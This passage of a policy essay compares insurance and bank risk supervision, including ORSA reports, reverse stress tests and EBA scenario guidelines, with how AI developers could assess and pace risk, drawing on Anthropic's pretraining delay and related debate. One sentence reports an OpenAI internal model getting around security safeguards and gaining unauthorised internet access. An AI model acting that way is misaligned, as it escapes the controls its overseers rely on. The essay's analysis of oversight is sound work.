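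None of the earlier steps looks alarming, and each saves money. But from the narrative, the health ministry can see that it needs to watch the number of training posts and, if training takes five years, act by 2031. With a six-year horizon and yearly reviews, the ministry would notice the danger in time.

A reverse stress test starts with a failure and works back to what could cause it, rather than starting with an event such as a storm. The PRA expects insurers to define business failure in their ORSA reports and then describe the events that could cause it. It also requires some banks to test their business plans in this way, and its guidance for them describes the method as a way to become more aware of a business model's weaknesses.

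Norrvik might define failure as holding too little capital to meet its Solvency Capital Requirement. It has a surplus of €80 million, so the board would look for combinations of events that could cost that much. In earlier examples, strict climate policies cut €50 million from the value of Norrvik's gas pipeline stake and €19 million from the value of its office building. Norrvik could survive either loss alone, but the same government might introduce both policies in the same year. A storm season that cost €11 million more than expected would then use up the surplus. Testing each event separately would not have revealed this.

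To apply this to AI, the ministry could start with a failure in which hospitals can't treat urgent patients without one company's model. It would then list what must have happened first, such as hospitals losing trained staff and disposing of older equipment, and rival suppliers closing. The ministry could prevent the failure by stopping any one of these, and keeping some older equipment might be much cheaper than training more doctors.

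A reverse stress test covers only failures that somebody thinks of, and a board can choose one so remote that nobody expects the board to act on it. Even so, supervisors may have given the method too small a role in climate risk. The PRA lets firms vary a few key assumptions instead of running a reverse stress test, and European banks don't have to include environmental risks in theirs. Insurers objected to long-term scenarios because numbers for 2056 are unreliable. A reverse stress test avoids much of this problem because it doesn't require a forecast of when the failure will happen.

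### How European banks will separate the two

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, separates short-term and long-term assessments in its *Guidelines on environmental scenario analysis* (2025). The guidelines apply from 1 January 2027. When drafting them, the EBA considered a horizon of up to five years, a longer one, or a separate exercise for each, and chose separate exercises. The worst climate effects will probably come in the long term, but banks can't measure them accurately that far ahead.

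The short exercise stress-tests the bank's capital and cash, typically over less than five years. The longer exercise, called a resilience analysis, covers at least ten years and tests whether the bank's business model will still work. The bank projects its profits under the scenario it considers most likely, then under several others. For the later years, it can give ranges instead of single figures.

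Suppose a bank lends to hotels on the coast where Norrvik sells insurance. The bank might use the stress test to estimate how many hotels would stop repaying their loans after a flood next winter, and the resilience analysis to examine whether insurers will still cover those hotels in 2037. The EBA warns that when insurers reduce their cover, property loses value and borrowers become riskier, so the bank could lose money even without a flood.

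The EBA also expects senior managers to approve one account of the most likely future and use it throughout the bank. A similar rule would be useful for AI, because a developer whose quarterly assessment assumed that AI would automate AI research by 2028 could not assume in its long-term assessment that office work would barely change before 2040. The EBA also tells banks not to concentrate on the mildest scenarios, since nobody can give meaningful probabilities for them.

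AI developers could copy this structure, with a quarterly assessment of fast risks and a yearly one that looks at least six years ahead. They would need to set the frequency themselves, because the EBA lets each bank decide how often to carry out its scenario analyses. Some slow harms come from many developers at once, so a public body might have to do part of the long-term assessment.

### What if a developer sees the danger and carries on?

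Better timing helps a developer find a danger, but the developer still has to act on it. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes "risk evaluation", the ability to track and forecast danger, from "capability restraint", the ability to hold back development when necessary. A developer could be good at risk evaluation and still keep developing because it expects its rivals to do so.

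In November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, by at least six weeks, to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation in full. He said the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had, and needed time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. He also said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay.

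*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from teams that make its models more capable to work such as alignment. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, but only after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Anthropic's delay is closer to the timing model's recommendation, because the company began to improve its defences before anything had gone wrong.

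Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival were three months behind, Anthropic would give up half its lead. But the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the figure is slightly higher. Anthropic has not stopped its research, so its staff can presumably keep improving their methods during the delay.

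The group has also estimated the effects of other measures. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei suggests a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that developers use no more than 15% of their computing power for research that makes AI more capable.

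| Measure | Estimated median or rough delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new frontier model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| 60 to 90-day wait for each new frontier model | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| 15% limit on computing power for capability research, from January 2027 | About a year | An intelligence explosion |

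The waiting periods have a larger effect partly because they apply to every new model, while the training delay happens once. The estimates are uncertain, and they come from people who want AI development to slow down much more. Larsen and Dean think even an extra year would probably be too little to prevent AI from taking over.

The estimate of two to three days measures only how much later the danger arrives, not what Anthropic does with the six weeks. If the company finishes a security upgrade in January that it would otherwise have finished in the middle of training, a thief will have less chance to steal the new model, even if similar models appear elsewhere almost as soon as before. The delay may therefore improve Anthropic's own security more than the world's readiness.

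Amodei rejects a complete stop as "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits and that developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also hopes to start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices to attract staff and customers.

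RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, defends this position with an example. Suppose there is an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic leads and a 60% chance if a rival does. If Anthropic stopped alone, the chance of a good outcome would fall by 20 percentage points, though even with Anthropic leading, the chance of a bad outcome is 20%. The weakness of this argument is that every developer can use it. Each may believe it is the most careful and keep going, though at most one can be right.

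Critics also doubt that Anthropic's example will help enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and considers even its safety standards badly inadequate. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States isn't that far ahead of China, so he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, asks whether the delay is real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the time refining them anyway.

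According to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), more than 1,000 employees of leading AI developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. With a joint limit, a developer wouldn't have to choose between slowing down alone and continuing with a model it considered dangerous.

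A rule borrowed from insurance could at least expose the problem. If a British insurer decides to accept a material risk, the PRA expects its ORSA report to explain why. Under the same rule, an AI developer that was continuing because of its rivals would have to say so in writing. A government that received the same explanation from five companies would know that better assessments alone would not solve the problem.

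### Where the insurance model fits badly

Insurers such as Norrvik, which pays thousands of claims a year, can check their estimates against past losses, even if climate change is making older records less useful. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes. If a developer had released 20 models without a catastrophe, and every release carried the same independent risk, that risk could still be as high as 14% per release at 95% confidence. The developer would need about 600 releases without a catastrophe to be equally confident that the risk was below 1 in 200, the one-year standard that insurers have to meet.

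Capital gives an insurer a common measure for very different risks. Norrvik's board can add a flood loss to a fall in the value of a pipeline and compare the total with its surplus. Anthropic raised its rating of one risk from "very low" to "low", but those words have no unit, so nobody can tell how much extra protection the change requires. Insurers also use capital to pay claims. An AI developer could hold billions of dollars in reserve and compensate some victims of a cyberattack, but the money would not stop an engineered disease from spreading.

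A supervisor reads each insurer's ORSA and can require more capital if the existing requirement doesn't reflect the firm's risks. The PRA also runs its own stress tests of some insurers, according to the Bank of England. From January 2027, EU law will require auditors to check the published balance sheets of all but small and specialised insurers. Larger insurers must also put different people in charge of risk management and internal audit. AI developers are beginning to hire outside auditors, but Amodei is still asking for an American law that would let the government block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Westover warns that if auditors face strong pressure to let development continue, they could end up rubber-stamping dangerous models. Auditors would also lack a clear standard for refusing approval, because nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that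 a model capable of causing great harm is safe.

Insurance supervision also focuses on whether the firm will survive. When the PRA revised its climate rules in 2025, the Bank of England consultation drew 20 responses complaining that the draft neglected the harm financial firms do to the climate. The PRA answered that its job is to keep firms sound and protect policyholders. An AI developer that copied an ORSA too closely could conclude that it was safe because it had enough money to survive a disaster caused by its own model.

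The amended Article 45 contains a better starting point for AI, because it will let a supervisor ask an insurer to analyse whether its own activities could endanger the whole financial system. Insurers will have to do this only on request, and small ones will be exempt. An AI developer would have to start every assessment with the equivalent question about harm to everyone else.
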